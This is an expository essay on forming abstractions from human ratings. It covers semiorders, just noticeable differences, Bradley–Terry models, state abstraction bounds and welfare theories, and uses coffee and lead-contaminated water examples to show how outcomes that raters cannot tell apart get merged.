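# Human ratings as the target of an abstraction: what happens to differences raters cannot tell apart

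## Why an abstraction might be built to predict human ratings

An abstraction is a rule that sorts detailed outcomes into classes and keeps only the class. For example, a weather log that records each day as "wet" or "dry" puts a drizzle and a flood in the same class, so a reader cannot tell which occurred. Representing people's values in a formal model requires abstractions, because a detailed model distinguishes far more outcomes than people have opinions about. One way to get an abstraction is to collect people's ratings of outcomes and keep just enough detail to predict those ratings. But raters miss small differences and contradict each other, and sometimes themselves. An abstraction can therefore predict their ratings perfectly and still merge outcomes that the same people would have wanted to keep separate.

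### Carrying values into a more detailed model

Such a rule is most clearly needed when a model of the world changes and the values have to be adapted to the new model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an artificial agent with a utility function, which assigns each state of the world a number for how good it is. The programmer defines this function in terms of the agent's ontology, its inventory of the states and things that exist. When the agent later adopts a better ontology, the states the function was defined on are no longer there. De Blanc's example is an agent that is taught classical physics and given the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, and a quantum model may not refer to atoms. The LessWrong article *ontology identification* raises the same difficulty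 for the seemingly precise goal of making diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, and that definition works only as long as the agent's representation of a carbon atom does.

De Blanc's repair maps the new states back to the old ones. Let $O_0$ be the old set of states, $O_1$ the new set, and $U$ the utility function on $O_0$. If a map $\phi$ sends each new state to a counterpart among the old ones, then $U(\phi(s))$ gives any new state $s$ the utility of its counterpart. (De Blanc lets $\phi$ return a probability distribution over old states, in which case the utility is an average.) Two new states with the same counterpart get the same utility, so $\phi$ is an abstraction, and whoever picks $\phi$ decides which of the newly visible differences have no effect on utility.

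There are many maps to choose from. In de Blanc's test case, the agent starts with a model of a corridor that has four cells. It can step left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. The corridor turns out to have five cells. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 ways to match each new cell to an old one, not counting probabilistic maps. Most of these are silly, and ruling them out requires a view about what a map should preserve. De Blanc wants it to preserve movement and sensing. Translating a state into the other model, taking a step there and translating back should give nearly the same prediction as taking the step directly, and the two models should predict similar sensor readings.

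De Blanc ran a simple search program for maps that meet this standard as closely as possible. The best result of ten runs matched the ends of the long corridor to the ends of the short one and divided the middle cell almost evenly between the two old middle cells. The right end got utility 1 and every other cell got 0, as one would hope. The search also found several other local optima, maps that no small adjustment improves. De Blanc concedes that one could, with some stretching, defend standing one step short of the right end, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought. He calls his method ad hoc. Even perfect predictive agreement would not settle the matter in general, because two models can make identical predictions with quite different internal variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which translation is still guaranteed.

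De Blanc's search for $\phi$ does not use the utility function, so his map keeps what matters for moving and seeing, whether or not anybody cares about it. Making the map keep what people care about requires a criterion that involves people. Ratings are the obvious candidate, because researchers can collect many of them and check predictions against new ones. But de Blanc rejects defining an agent's goal entirely through its own inputs, such as a reward signal, because a reward is only a proxy for the changes in the world that its designers want. The same caution applies to ratings, which are also a proxy for what people care about.

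### What a prediction target keeps and what it discards

The prediction target is the quantity that an abstraction must still be able to predict after it has discarded detail. Given a target, statistics has a standard answer to how much detail can go. Let $X$ be the outcome in full detail and $Y$ the target, such as a person's rating. A summary of $X$ is a sufficient statistic for $Y$ if the rest of $X$ carries no further information about $Y$ once you know the summary. $X$ itself is trivially sufficient. The minimal sufficient statistic is the coarsest sufficient summary, which *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences* describes as one you can compute from any other sufficient statistic.

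James, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2017), in *Trimming the Independent Fat*, give a direct recipe for it. Put two outcomes $x$ and $x'$ in the same class exactly when

$$P(Y \mid X = x) = P(Y \mid X = x'),$$

that is, when they give the target the same probability distribution. Each such class is an equivalence class, a set of outcomes that the abstraction treats as the same, and the resulting classes are unique apart from what one chooses to call them. Merging any two of them would lose something about $Y$. Splitting one gains nothing, and *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020), which uses the same construction to predict the future of a process from its past, calls further splitting useless. It is useless for predicting $Y$, that is. A different target can make the same split indispensable.

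Take four kinds of tap water that a town might end up with, and three possible targets, with invented probabilities:

| Outcome | Taster rates it "good" | Child's blood test shows high lead a year later | Taster who has also read the lab report rates it "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pleasant taste, no lead | 90% | 2% | 90% |
| B: pleasant taste, lead | 90% | 20% | 5% |
| C: earthy taste, no lead | 40% | 2% | 50% |
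| D: earthy taste, lead | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| **Equivalence classes** | {A, B}, {C, D} | {A, C}, {B, D} | {A}, {C}, {B, D} |

The water is the same in every column and only the target changes. The tasting abstraction loses nothing about how tasters rate, but it puts safe water in the same class as contaminated water. Lead is a hidden difference here, meaning one that matters to people but does not show in what the rater sees or attends to. The lab report reveals it, but B and D still share a class because tasters who know about the lead reject both at the same rate. If the town had to live with one of the two for a month, its people might well care about the difference in taste, which an abstraction built for this target would have discarded.

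### The forms that ratings take

The format of a rating limits which distinctions a rater can record. The simplest format is a score for one outcome at a time. A "like" button is a score with two values, so it doesn't distinguish between things a person barely likes and things they love. A scale from 1 to 5 allows finer distinctions but requires raters to agree on what a 4 means. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, warn that even after careful training, use of such a scale can vary a good deal between participants, and from day to day for the same participant. They describe the LIVE dataset, a well-known collection of image-quality scores gathered in seven sessions, each covering one kind of distortion. Putting all the scores on a common scale took eight more experiments.

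In a forced choice, the rater sees two outcomes and has to pick one. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) notes that people often find this far easier than giving calibrated scores. Comparisons have become the usual data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the practice, describes graded versions in which the rater also marks how strong the preference is. A five-point scale has a middle point for ties, which the eight-point scales in some early projects lacked.

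Other interfaces let the rater decline to choose. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) classifies a comparison with a "can't tell" button as non-forced choice. The button lets a rater who sees no difference report a tie in a single answer, whereas without it the rater has to guess, and the tie appears only as a roughly even split over many trials.

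### Three signs of limited resolution

A rater's resolution is the smallest difference between outcomes that the rater's judgments respond to. Ties are the most obvious sign that it has a limit. A direct tie is a pair of outcomes that a rater compares and either cannot tell apart or calls equal. A rater can call two outcomes equal while seeing clearly that they differ. For example, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk show one photograph spoiled by blur and another spoiled by noise. The two are easy to tell apart, but a viewer may find them equally far from a perfect picture.

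Intransitive judgments, in which a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, are another sign. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk trace natural cases to options with more than one aspect of interest, where different aspects prevail in different comparisons. The rater may see the options well in such a case but lacks a single scale on which to place them. Ties can also be intransitive. A rater may be unable to tell A from B or B from C and still clearly prefer A to C. This pattern is typical of a semiorder, in which one item beats another only if its value is higher by more than a fixed threshold.

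Raters also disagree with each other, and one rater's judgments can change over time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgments that people make under particular instructions, in a cultural context and often under time pressure, so two reasonable annotators may disagree. A labeller may also reward a confident answer that is wrong. When one person answers the same question differently on different days, a plausible explanation is that they cannot reliably tell the options apart. Disagreement between people is harder to interpret, because they may see the same difference equally well but value it differently.

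### Measuring resolution

Psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, measures resolution in just noticeable differences. A just noticeable difference is one that a rater detects at a stated rate, here 75% correct when forced to choose between two options. That rate is midway between guessing (50%) and certainty (100%). A rater who notices the difference on half of the trials and guesses on the rest will average 75%.

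The psychometric curve plots the chance of a correct choice against the size of the difference. For matters of taste, where no answer is correct, the vertical axis is the chance of choosing the item with the higher underlying score. A model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927 gives the curve its shape. Each time a rater looks at an item, the item makes an impression that varies at random around its true quality $q$, following a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread for every item, and the rater picks whichever item makes the better impression. The chance of choosing item $i$ over item $j$ is then

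$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{q_i - q_j}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the spread of the difference between the two impressions. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk set $\sigma$ to 1.4826, so that a difference of one unit gives 75%. Two units give 91%. Going the other way, from choices to distances, 23 wins in 30 comparisons put two items about 1.08 units apart. Because their raters judge quality and not visibility, they call the unit a just objectionable difference.

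The 75% mark is a convention, and nothing special happens to the curve there. By the same formula, a difference of a tenth of a unit moves the choice rate from 50% to about 53%. No rater would report noticing that difference, but the two rates are different distributions, so the rule for equivalence classes would put the pair in different classes, given enough choices to detect the difference.

The Bradley–Terry model does the same job with a slightly different curve, and it is the standard choice for learning from preferences. Every item has a score $r$, and

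$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

The log odds of choosing $i$ over $j$ equal the difference of their scores. If raters choose A over B at odds of 3 to 1, and B over C at 3 to 1, the model implies 9 to 1 for A over C. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these odds. Pukdee and colleagues prove that real comparison data need not fit the model. The model cannot fit an intransitive cycle, because no set of scores puts A above B, B above C and C above A.

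The basic model also doesn't allow for ties. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that the basic model often gives tied pairs sizeable score gaps, as though raters had clearly preferred one option. It adds "tie" as a third possible answer, which moves those gaps towards zero. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk tested a cruder treatment, which counts each tie as half a vote for each side. They simulated raters who answered "no preference" whenever a difference fell below a personal threshold of about 0.7 units, and the estimated distances came out too small. They recommend not letting raters answer "tie" for this kind of analysis, although they note that researchers still disagree about this.

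People who build an abstraction from ratings have four options for outcomes that raters cannot tell apart. They can accept the resolution of the ratings and put those outcomes in the same class. They can pool many ratings to recover a finer scale, assuming that small differences shift the odds of each rating even when no single rater notices them. They can keep tied outcomes separate, because a tie may reflect missing information rather than equal worth. Or they can instead predict informed judgement, the rating a person would give with more time, evidence or help.

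## How ratings are turned into equivalence classes

The simplest way to turn ratings into equivalence classes is to put two outcomes together whenever a rater cannot tell them apart. Theories of preference traditionally do this. Luce (1956) observes in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* that they assume indifference is transitive, so someone who is indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, is also indifferent between x and z. Equivalence classes need this property because two outcomes that each share a class with y must also share a class with each other. Direct ties often lack it, since a rater may be unable to tell x from y, or y from z, but still be able to tell x from z. A list of ties therefore doesn't determine the classes by itself, and whoever builds the abstraction has to add a rule.

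### Luce's cups of coffee

*Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) quotes the example that made the problem famous. A person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. They are offered 401 cups, the first with one cube of sugar and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last has five. The drinker will be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups. If indifference were transitive, they would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but they prefer the first.

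The economist Armstrong had made a similar point in 1939 with bread and cheese. Both examples are thought experiments, and they require only that steps too small to notice add up to a difference large enough to notice. A commute that gets longer by one second at a time would work as well.

### Semiorders

Luce accepted that ties can be intransitive and asked what structure they still have. Write $x \succ y$ when the rater visibly prefers $x$ to $y$, and call the pair a direct tie when neither $x \succ y$ nor $y \succ x$ holds. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, give a simplified version of Luce's axioms that Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes worked out in 1958. The relation $\succ$ is a semiorder if, for all outcomes $w, x, y, z$:

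1. $x \succ x$ never holds.
2. If $w \succ x$ and $y \succ z$, then $w \succ z$ or $y \succ x$.
3. If $w \succ x$ and $x \succ y$, then $w \succ z$ or $z \succ y$.

The last two axioms are easier to see on a line with a fixed threshold. In axiom 2, the higher of the two winners, $w$ and $y$, must also exceed the other's loser by more than the threshold. In axiom 3, $w$ and $y$ are more than two thresholds apart, so no $z$ can be within one threshold of both.

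The axioms can fail. For example, axiom 2 is false for a rater who ranks two coffees and ranks two teas but cannot compare any coffee with any tea. This rater ranks neither the better coffee above the worse tea nor the better tea above the worse coffee. Axiom 3 rules out intransitive cycles. A semiorder therefore describes a rater with a single scale and limited resolution.

Scott and Suppes proved that for a finite set of outcomes the axioms are equivalent to the existence of a scale with a constant threshold. A relation satisfies them exactly when you can choose a number $u(x)$ for each outcome and a positive number $\delta$ such that

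$$x \succ y \iff u(x) > u(y) + \delta.$$

Luce had let the threshold vary from item to item. Suppes and Zinnes point out that it can always be made constant, though they find Luce's weaker result more intuitive. Making it constant stretches the scale where the rater discriminates well and squeezes it where the rater doesn't. So $u$ measures how noticeable differences are, which may not be how much they matter. For example, a rater who judges floods from aerial photographs might notice one more ruined house among three but not among three hundred. The three-hundredth house may then add far less to $u$ than the third, even if its loss matters just as much.

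With infinitely many outcomes the theorem can fail. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2021), in *Unit representation of semiorders I*, explain that a constant threshold is impossible if an infinite chain of visible preferences fits between two outcomes. Suppose someone visibly prefers each salary in an infinite sequence to the one before it, but would refuse all of them to keep their child alive. Each raise adds more than $\delta$ to $u$, so the values of the salaries eventually exceed any finite number, and the child's life cannot be given a value above all of them.

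### Three rules for drawing the classes

Suppose a drinker values five cups of coffee at 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, and a difference shows only if it exceeds 1. Of the ten pairs, three show a preference and seven are direct ties.

| Cup | Value | Beats | Ties with | Loses to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | none | b, c | d, e |
| b | 0.4 | none | a, c, d | e |
| c | 0.8 | none | a, b, d, e | none |
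| d | 1.2 | a | b, c, e | none |
| e | 1.6 | a, b | c, d | none |

No set of classes can match these judgments exactly. Cup a ties with c, and c ties with e, but e beats a. Any rule must therefore either put a and e in the same class or separate at least one tied pair. The following three rules handle this conflict in different ways.

**Chaining** puts two cups in the same class if a chain of direct ties connects them. The chain a–b–c–d–e puts all five cups in one class, including all three pairs in which the drinker has a visible preference. Bouyssou and Pirlot call these classes indifference-connected components and prove that chaining divides a set only where every outcome above the division visibly beats every outcome below it. Luce's 401 cups have no such division, so chaining puts the cup with one cube of sugar in the same class as the cup with five. If the cups with between two and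 four cubes were removed, the rest would form two classes, provided the drinker can taste a difference of two cubes. Putting the removed cups back would merge the two classes again, even though the drinker's opinion of the other cups had not changed.

**Binning** cuts the scale into intervals and groups the cups in each interval. Bins of width 0.8 starting at 0 give {a, b}, {c, d} and {e}. Because the bins are narrower than the threshold, no class contains a visible preference. But binning separates b from c and keeps c with d, even though both pairs are 0.4 apart and no rater with this threshold can tell the cups in either pair apart. Starting the first bin at −0.4 would give {a}, {b, c} and {d, e}, and the judgments provide no reason to prefer either starting point.

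Bins also need numbers, and comparisons determine the numbers only loosely. The proof in Suppes and Zinnes contains a recipe for producing them. Number the cups from 0 at the bottom and set the threshold to 1. Every cup $i$ that ties with the lowest cup gets the value $i/(i+1)$. For any other cup, let $j$ be the lowest cup it ties with, and set

$$x_i = \frac{i}{i+1}\,x_j + \frac{1}{i+1}\,x_{j-1} + 1.$$

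Cup $i$ is then more than one threshold above the last cup it beats but within one threshold of the next cup. The five cups get the values 0, 0.5, 0.67, 1.375 and 1.63, which reproduce all ten judgments just as well as the original values do. Bins of width 0.8 now give {a, b, c}, {d} and {e}, so two researchers with the same comparisons and the same binning rule could merge different cups.

An outcome's **comparison profile** is the full list of how it fares against every other outcome. Two cups go in the same class only if they have the same profile. Suppes and Zinnes define this using ties alone: $x$ and $y$ are equivalent if every outcome that ties with one also ties with the other. This relation is transitive even when ties are not. In the table every row is different, so each of the five cups gets its own class, even though raters cannot tell adjacent cups apart directly. For example,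 cups a and b taste the same side by side, but d beats a and only ties with b.

| Rule | Classes | Visible preferences inside a class | Direct ties split between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaining | {a, b, c, d, e} | 3 of 3 | 0 of 7 |
| Bins of width 0.8 | {a, b}, {c, d}, {e} | 0 of 3 | 5 of 7 |
| Comparison profiles | {a}, {b}, {c}, {d}, {e} | 0 of 3 | 7 of 7 |

When the goal is to predict the results of all the comparisons, the profile classes are the minimal sufficient statistic. Bins lose some information about those results. For example, c and d share a bin, but a ties with c and loses to d.

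How finely profiles divide items depends on which other items are available for comparison. If a and e were missing, b, c and d would tie with each other and fall into one class. Two cups valued at $x$ and $y$, with $x < y$, get different profiles only if a third cup lies between $x+1$ and $y+1$ or between $x-1$ and $y-1$, where it is more than one threshold away from one of them but not from the other. The smaller the difference between $x$ and $y$, the harder it is to find such a cup. If Luce's drinker notices a difference only when it exceeds one cube of sugar, profiles separate all 401 cups. If the difference has to exceed two and a half cubes, the 101 cups in the middle tie with every cup and share a class, which leaves 301 classes.

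The profile rule is also fragile. Suppose the drinker is distracted and calls b and e equal. Cups b and c then tie with everything, while d and e both beat only a. This one changed answer reduces the five classes to three: {a}, {b, c} and {d, e}. Real raters do not have a sharp threshold, so answers like this one will vary. Anyone who wants the finer classes has to pool many noisy choices.

### A sixth cup with an unseen defect

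A sixth cup, c\*, tastes exactly like c but contains lead, as the contaminated tap water does. The drinker doesn't know this, so c\* ties with all the other cups in a comparison, just as c does.

Chaining puts c\* in the one big class. If the numbers come from taste, c\* gets 0.8 and goes into the bin with c and d. It has the same profile as c, so even the rule that separates all the original cups merges these two. No rule could detect the lead from these judgments, because swapping the labels c and c\* would leave the record unchanged. A rule that picked one of them as defective would be guessing.

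This kind of merging loses nothing if the goal is to represent the comparisons. Bouyssou and Pirlot assume that no two outcomes have the same profile, and note that otherwise a single member can represent each class. But merging can lose a great deal when the goal is to serve coffee, because an abstraction that treats c and c\* as the same gives no reason to serve one rather than the other.

Outcomes can be grouped together in two different ways. The drinker's limited resolution makes b and c tie, but their profiles still differ because the small difference between them affects comparisons with e. The difference between c and c\* affects no comparison. Finer measurement of the same judgments can help separate b from c, but separating c from c\* requires asking a different question or telling the drinker about the lead.

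### A full ranking from three preferences

Luce showed that a semiorder also contains a ranking finer than the rater's own preferences. In the version that Bouyssou and Pirlot call the trace, $x$ ranks at least as high as $y$ if $x$ beats everything that $y$ beats, and everything that beats $x$ also beats $y$. Cup e beats b, but no cup beats c, so c ranks above b. The same rule gives the order a, b, c, d, e from worst to best, although the drinker expressed only three preferences. The trace is a weak order, meaning a ranking that covers every pair and has transitive ties. Two cups tie in it exactly when they have the same profile.

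The philosopher Nelson Goodman had used the same idea for appearances in *The Structure of Appearance* (1951). By his criterion, two things have the same apparent quality only if they match exactly the same things. Graff (1997), in *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, applies this criterion to Michael Dummett's imaginary observer, whose eyesight is so poor that he can distinguish only four positions in his visual field. Suppose two clock hands look to him to be in the same place when they are less than 90° apart and in different places when they are more than 90° apart. For any two hands at slightly different angles, a third hand can be less than 90° from one and more than 90° from the other. The third hand then matches only one of them, so Goodman's criterion assigns the two hands different apparent positions. This gives the observer infinitely many apparent positions, even though he can distinguish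 only four.

Dummett took this as evidence that the criterion does not identify anything we would normally call an apparent quality. Ratings raise a similar worry, because comparison profiles can divide outcomes into far more classes than any rater could tell apart directly, and it's not obvious that a person's values include all those distinctions. But the profiles reflect real differences in what raters notice. Someone choosing between a and d will notice that a is worse, but would not notice that b is worse than d.

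### Does "looks the same" really fail to be transitive?

Delia Graff, who later published as Delia Graff Fara, denied that appearances behave like the cups of coffee in Luce's example. In *Phenomenal continua and the sorites*, Fara (2001) takes it as a truism that if two things look the same and one looks red, the other does too. In a row of thirty colour patches, each might look the same as its neighbours even though the first looks red and the last looks orange. Applying the truism 29 times would then imply that the last patch looks red. Fara keeps the truism and argues that we have no good reason to believe that such a row exists.

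In the thesis, Graff notes that patch 15 may look one way beside patch 14 and another way beside patch 16. If so, ties between pairs seen one after another don't show a failure of transitivity, because the look of patch 15 changed between comparisons. She gives the example of heights measured in different years. If Michael was taller than Graham in 1990, Graham was taller than Dan in 1985, and Dan was taller than Michael in 1995, nobody would conclude that "taller than" is non-transitive. This is a problem for comparison data because raters usually see pairs one after another, and the profile rule assumes that an outcome has the same value in every pair.

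She also argues that Dummett's observer is impossible. Her example is a clock with translucent hands, a red one at twelve o'clock, a yellow one at two and a blue one at four. The yellow hand is supposed to look to him as if it is in the same place as the red one, so that he sees orange there, and also in the same place as the blue one, so that he sees green there. But the red and blue hands look to be in different places, so the yellow hand must look to be in two places at once. If that makes no sense for him, it makes no sense for people with better eyesight, who are supposed to differ from him only in degree.

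Graff suggests that slow changes seem invisible because an appearance can change without our noticing. Suppose a friend asks whether she looks different, and you can't find anything. Then she says that she has lightened her hair, and you see that its colour does look different from yesterday. Graff thinks it looked different all along and you failed to notice. She concludes that either we have infinite powers of discrimination, or apparently smooth changes really look like a series of tiny jumps. I would give intuition no weight here, since Graff herself says that we cannot be sure which kind of experience we have.

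Chuard and Corry, in *Looks Non-transitive!*, reply that the truism is compatible with non-transitive looks. Patch 5 may look the same as patch 6, and 6 the same as 7, while 5 and 7 look slightly different and all three look red. Even if Fara is right that no whole row leads from red to orange in this way, three patches are enough to show that "looks the same" is non-transitive. Chuard and Corry also defend the ordinary argument from limited eyesight. Suppose changes smaller than some amount $\varepsilon$ cannot affect a person's experience through the normal working of the senses. An object that changes by ¾$\varepsilon$, and then by another ¾$\varepsilon$, will look the same before and after each step, but the total change of 1½$\varepsilon$ may be visible.

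In another reply, *Perceptual Indiscriminability*, de Clercq and Horsten (2004) defend a proof by the philosopher Crispin Wright that starts from a gradual process whose unnoticeable changes add up to a noticeable one. Pagin (2012), in *A Note on the Phenomenal Sorites*, accepts that appearances depend on context but argues that a modified version of non-transitivity still holds. Farkas, in *Indiscriminability and Sameness of Appearance*, defines two experiences as matching when they involve the same phenomenal properties (the ways things appear in them). Matching is then transitive by definition, but a rater's failure to report a difference is only evidence of a match.

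Ties in ratings can be intransitive whether Fara or her critics are right, because a "can't tell" button records what a rater notices, and Fara allows that people fail to notice differences in how things look. The dispute matters more for what the profile classes mean. On Fara's view, b and c may taste different to the drinker, in which case the profiles reflect a difference in the drinker's experience. Her critics hold that the two cups may taste exactly the same, and the profiles would then separate them only because they compare differently with e.

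### Approximate similarity in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, has the same difficulty in a setting where one can calculate the cost of merging. An agent that treats similar states as one has less to learn. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards, where each step into the future multiplies the reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Merging states with identical $Q^*$ for every action is safe but rarely possible. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, in their 2016 paper *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, allow a class to contain two states if

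$$|Q^*(s_1,a) - Q^*(s_2,a)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

They show that an agent that plans with the merged states loses at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

in total reward compared with an optimal agent. The bound comes from two steps. Averaging over a class adds an error of up to $\varepsilon$ at each time step, and with discounting these errors add up to at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. An agent whose estimates are off by that much may overrate the action it picks and underrate the best one, so a single decision can cost twice the error. Adding up over all future decisions brings in another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

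The guarantee is weak when the agent looks far ahead. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent can collect at most 10 and the bound is $200\varepsilon$, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.05. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the maximum is 100 and the bound is $20{,}000\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.005.

"Within $\varepsilon$ of each other" is not transitive, so many different sets of classes satisfy the condition. Merging states through a chain of close pairs can violate it. If five states have the values of the five cups and $\varepsilon$ is 1, chaining puts 0 and 1.6 in the same class, which the condition forbids. A chain of $n$ states can spread over $(n-1)\varepsilon$, so the bound grows by a factor of $n-1$. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al., 2018) instead uses bins, merging states only if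 their values fall in the same interval for every action. This restores transitivity and makes the classes easy to compute, but it separates some states whose values are very close.

These bounds concern only the agent's reward. If the reward comes from taste ratings, serving c and serving c\* have exactly the same value, so merging them satisfies the condition with $\varepsilon = 0$. The bound on lost reward is then zero, even though the drinker still gets the lead.

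### Scores support few classes

All of this assumes that raters compare outcomes side by side. If they score outcomes one at a time instead, all the outcomes with the same score can form a class. But people can use only a small number of classes reliably. George Miller's 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* collected experiments in which people heard, tasted or saw one stimulus at a time and had to say which one it was. Listeners never confused two or three tones of different pitch, but they often made mistakes with five or more. Miller measured performance in bits, where $n$ bits correspond to identifying $2^n$ equally likely alternatives without error. People managed about 2.5 bits for pitch, or roughly six classes. They managed about five classes for loudness and about four for saltiness.

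Miller notes that a listener may identify five high tones without error, and five low tones without error, but still make mistakes when all ten are in one series. Poor hearing does not explain the limit, because the same listener can easily hear the difference between neighbouring tones in a direct comparison. Giving outcomes scores can therefore merge ones that raters would easily tell apart side by side, which direct ties by definition cannot do.

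Later research qualifies Miller's numbers, but people can still tell more stimuli apart by comparing them than by scoring them one at a time. Stewart, Brown and Chater, in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (2005), propose that people identify a stimulus by its difference from the previous one, without consulting a lasting internal scale. If so, an outcome's score depends partly on what the rater saw just before it. Dodds and colleagues, in *Increasing Capacity* (2011), found that extensive practice, which few people who rate outcomes get, substantially improved people's identification of line lengths, line angles and pitch, but not loudness.

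Asking for several scores also lets raters distinguish more outcomes. In one experiment that Miller describes, tones varied in six respects and listeners rated each respect separately, which raised the total to about 7.2 bits, or some 150 classes. Outcomes that people care about usually differ in many respects, so separate scores for taste, price and safety would distinguish more of them than a single overall score. However, each extra score has to concern something the rater can perceive. A drinker who doesn't know about the lead would give c and c\* the same safety score.

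Pairwise comparison is not limited to six or seven classes, since profiles can in principle separate all 401 of Luce's cups. But comparing every pair once takes 80,200 comparisons, whereas scoring each cup once takes 401 tastings, and noisy raters would have to repeat many of the comparisons.

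## The case for accepting the resolution that ratings have

The simplest reason to put cups b and c in one class is that a drinker who cannot tell them apart seems to lose nothing if a waiter swaps them. Some people who accept the resolution of ratings think that welfare consists in experience, so a difference that nobody can experience makes nobody better or worse off. Others think that preferences are just choices. There are also practical reasons: merging similar outcomes may do little harm, and finer classes may mostly record noise. These arguments support different amounts of merging, and cases in which many unnoticeable steps add up to agony are a problem for all of them.

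### Welfare as experience

Suppose that how well a person's life goes depends only on how it feels. Then, as Spiekermann (2014) explains in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, a physical cause such as the voltage of an electric shock matters morally only through the pain it produces. More voltage never means less pain, but a small increase may leave the pain the same. If so, an abstraction that keeps the pain and drops the voltage loses nothing that matters to the person.

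The economist Francis Edgeworth used the limits of perception to compare pleasures between people. His unit in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) was the smallest increase in pleasure a person can perceive, and he proposed that "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." By this principle, a change that gives one person three such increments and takes two from another does more good than harm. Edgeworth thought the principle could not be proved.

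The economist Yew-Kwang Ng tried to derive it from weaker assumptions in *Bentham or Bergson?* (1975), and gives a simpler version in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. He starts from finite sensibility, the fact that people cannot perceive arbitrarily small differences. He adds an axiom, Weak Majority Preference, under which x is better for society than y if at least half of the people prefer x and nobody prefers y. (The condition is slightly more complicated when the number of people is odd.) The others may be a little worse off under x, as long as they do not notice. Ng also assumes that social welfare varies continuously with each person's utility.

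Take four people, and let one unit be the largest change in utility that a person fails to notice. Two changes happen in turn:

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second change | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Total | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Nobody notices the first change. If Ann and Ben had gained even slightly more, they would have noticed, and under the axiom the change would be an improvement because Cara and Dev notice no loss. If Cara and Dev had lost even slightly more, it would be a change for the worse. The first change lies on the boundary between these cases, so by continuity it leaves social welfare the same. The second does too, for the same reason. Together the two changes move two units from Dev to Ann without affecting social welfare. The same construction works for any two people and any starting point, and Ng concludes that social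 welfare depends only on the sum of everyone's utilities, measured in these units.

Ng's argument gives weight to unnoticed losses. Dev notices neither of his losses when it happens, but together they count for as much as Ann's gains. An abstraction that set every unnoticed loss to zero would record no loss for Dev, even though he would clearly prefer his original situation to his final one. Finite sensibility supplies a unit for adding up differences in welfare, and using it this way does not require ignoring smaller differences.

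### One person, one just noticeable difference

In *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) reach almost the same result from a different axiom, which they call Consistency. Suppose two allocations of goods differ only in what one person gets. Consistency requires society to prefer one of them if and only if that person does, so if the person cannot tell the difference, society must be indifferent.

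Let $u_i$ be person $i$'s utility and $\delta_i$ the threshold that a difference in $u_i$ must exceed before the person has a preference. Society has its own utility $u_0$ and threshold $\delta_0$. Argenziano and Gilboa prove that Consistency implies

$$u_0(x) = c + \sum_i \frac{\delta_0}{\delta_i}\,u_i(x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is what person $i$ gets and $c$ is a constant. Dividing by $\delta_i$ counts each person's utility in just noticeable differences, so people who notice smaller changes get more weight.

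Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) illustrate this in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, an earlier version of the paper, with Jim, who uses a wheelchair, and Bob, who can walk. Both want the one parking space beside their office. Suppose Jim notices every extra 20 metres of travel and Bob only every extra 200. A space 400 metres closer then saves Jim 20 just noticeable differences and Bob two, so Jim should get it. Most people would agree, and the theory needs no separate judgment that Jim's needs matter more.

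The formula is exact only for allocations that differ by whole numbers of just noticeable differences for each person. For other allocations, the theorem guarantees only that $u_0$ rises continuously with each person's utility. It doesn't determine how much a loss of half a threshold counts, which is what we need to know about differences inside a class. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest filling the gaps by imposing Consistency at every detection rate from 50% upwards, with further axioms to connect the rates. The thresholds then shrink towards zero and the sum holds everywhere, but this approach assumes that smaller and smaller differences count.

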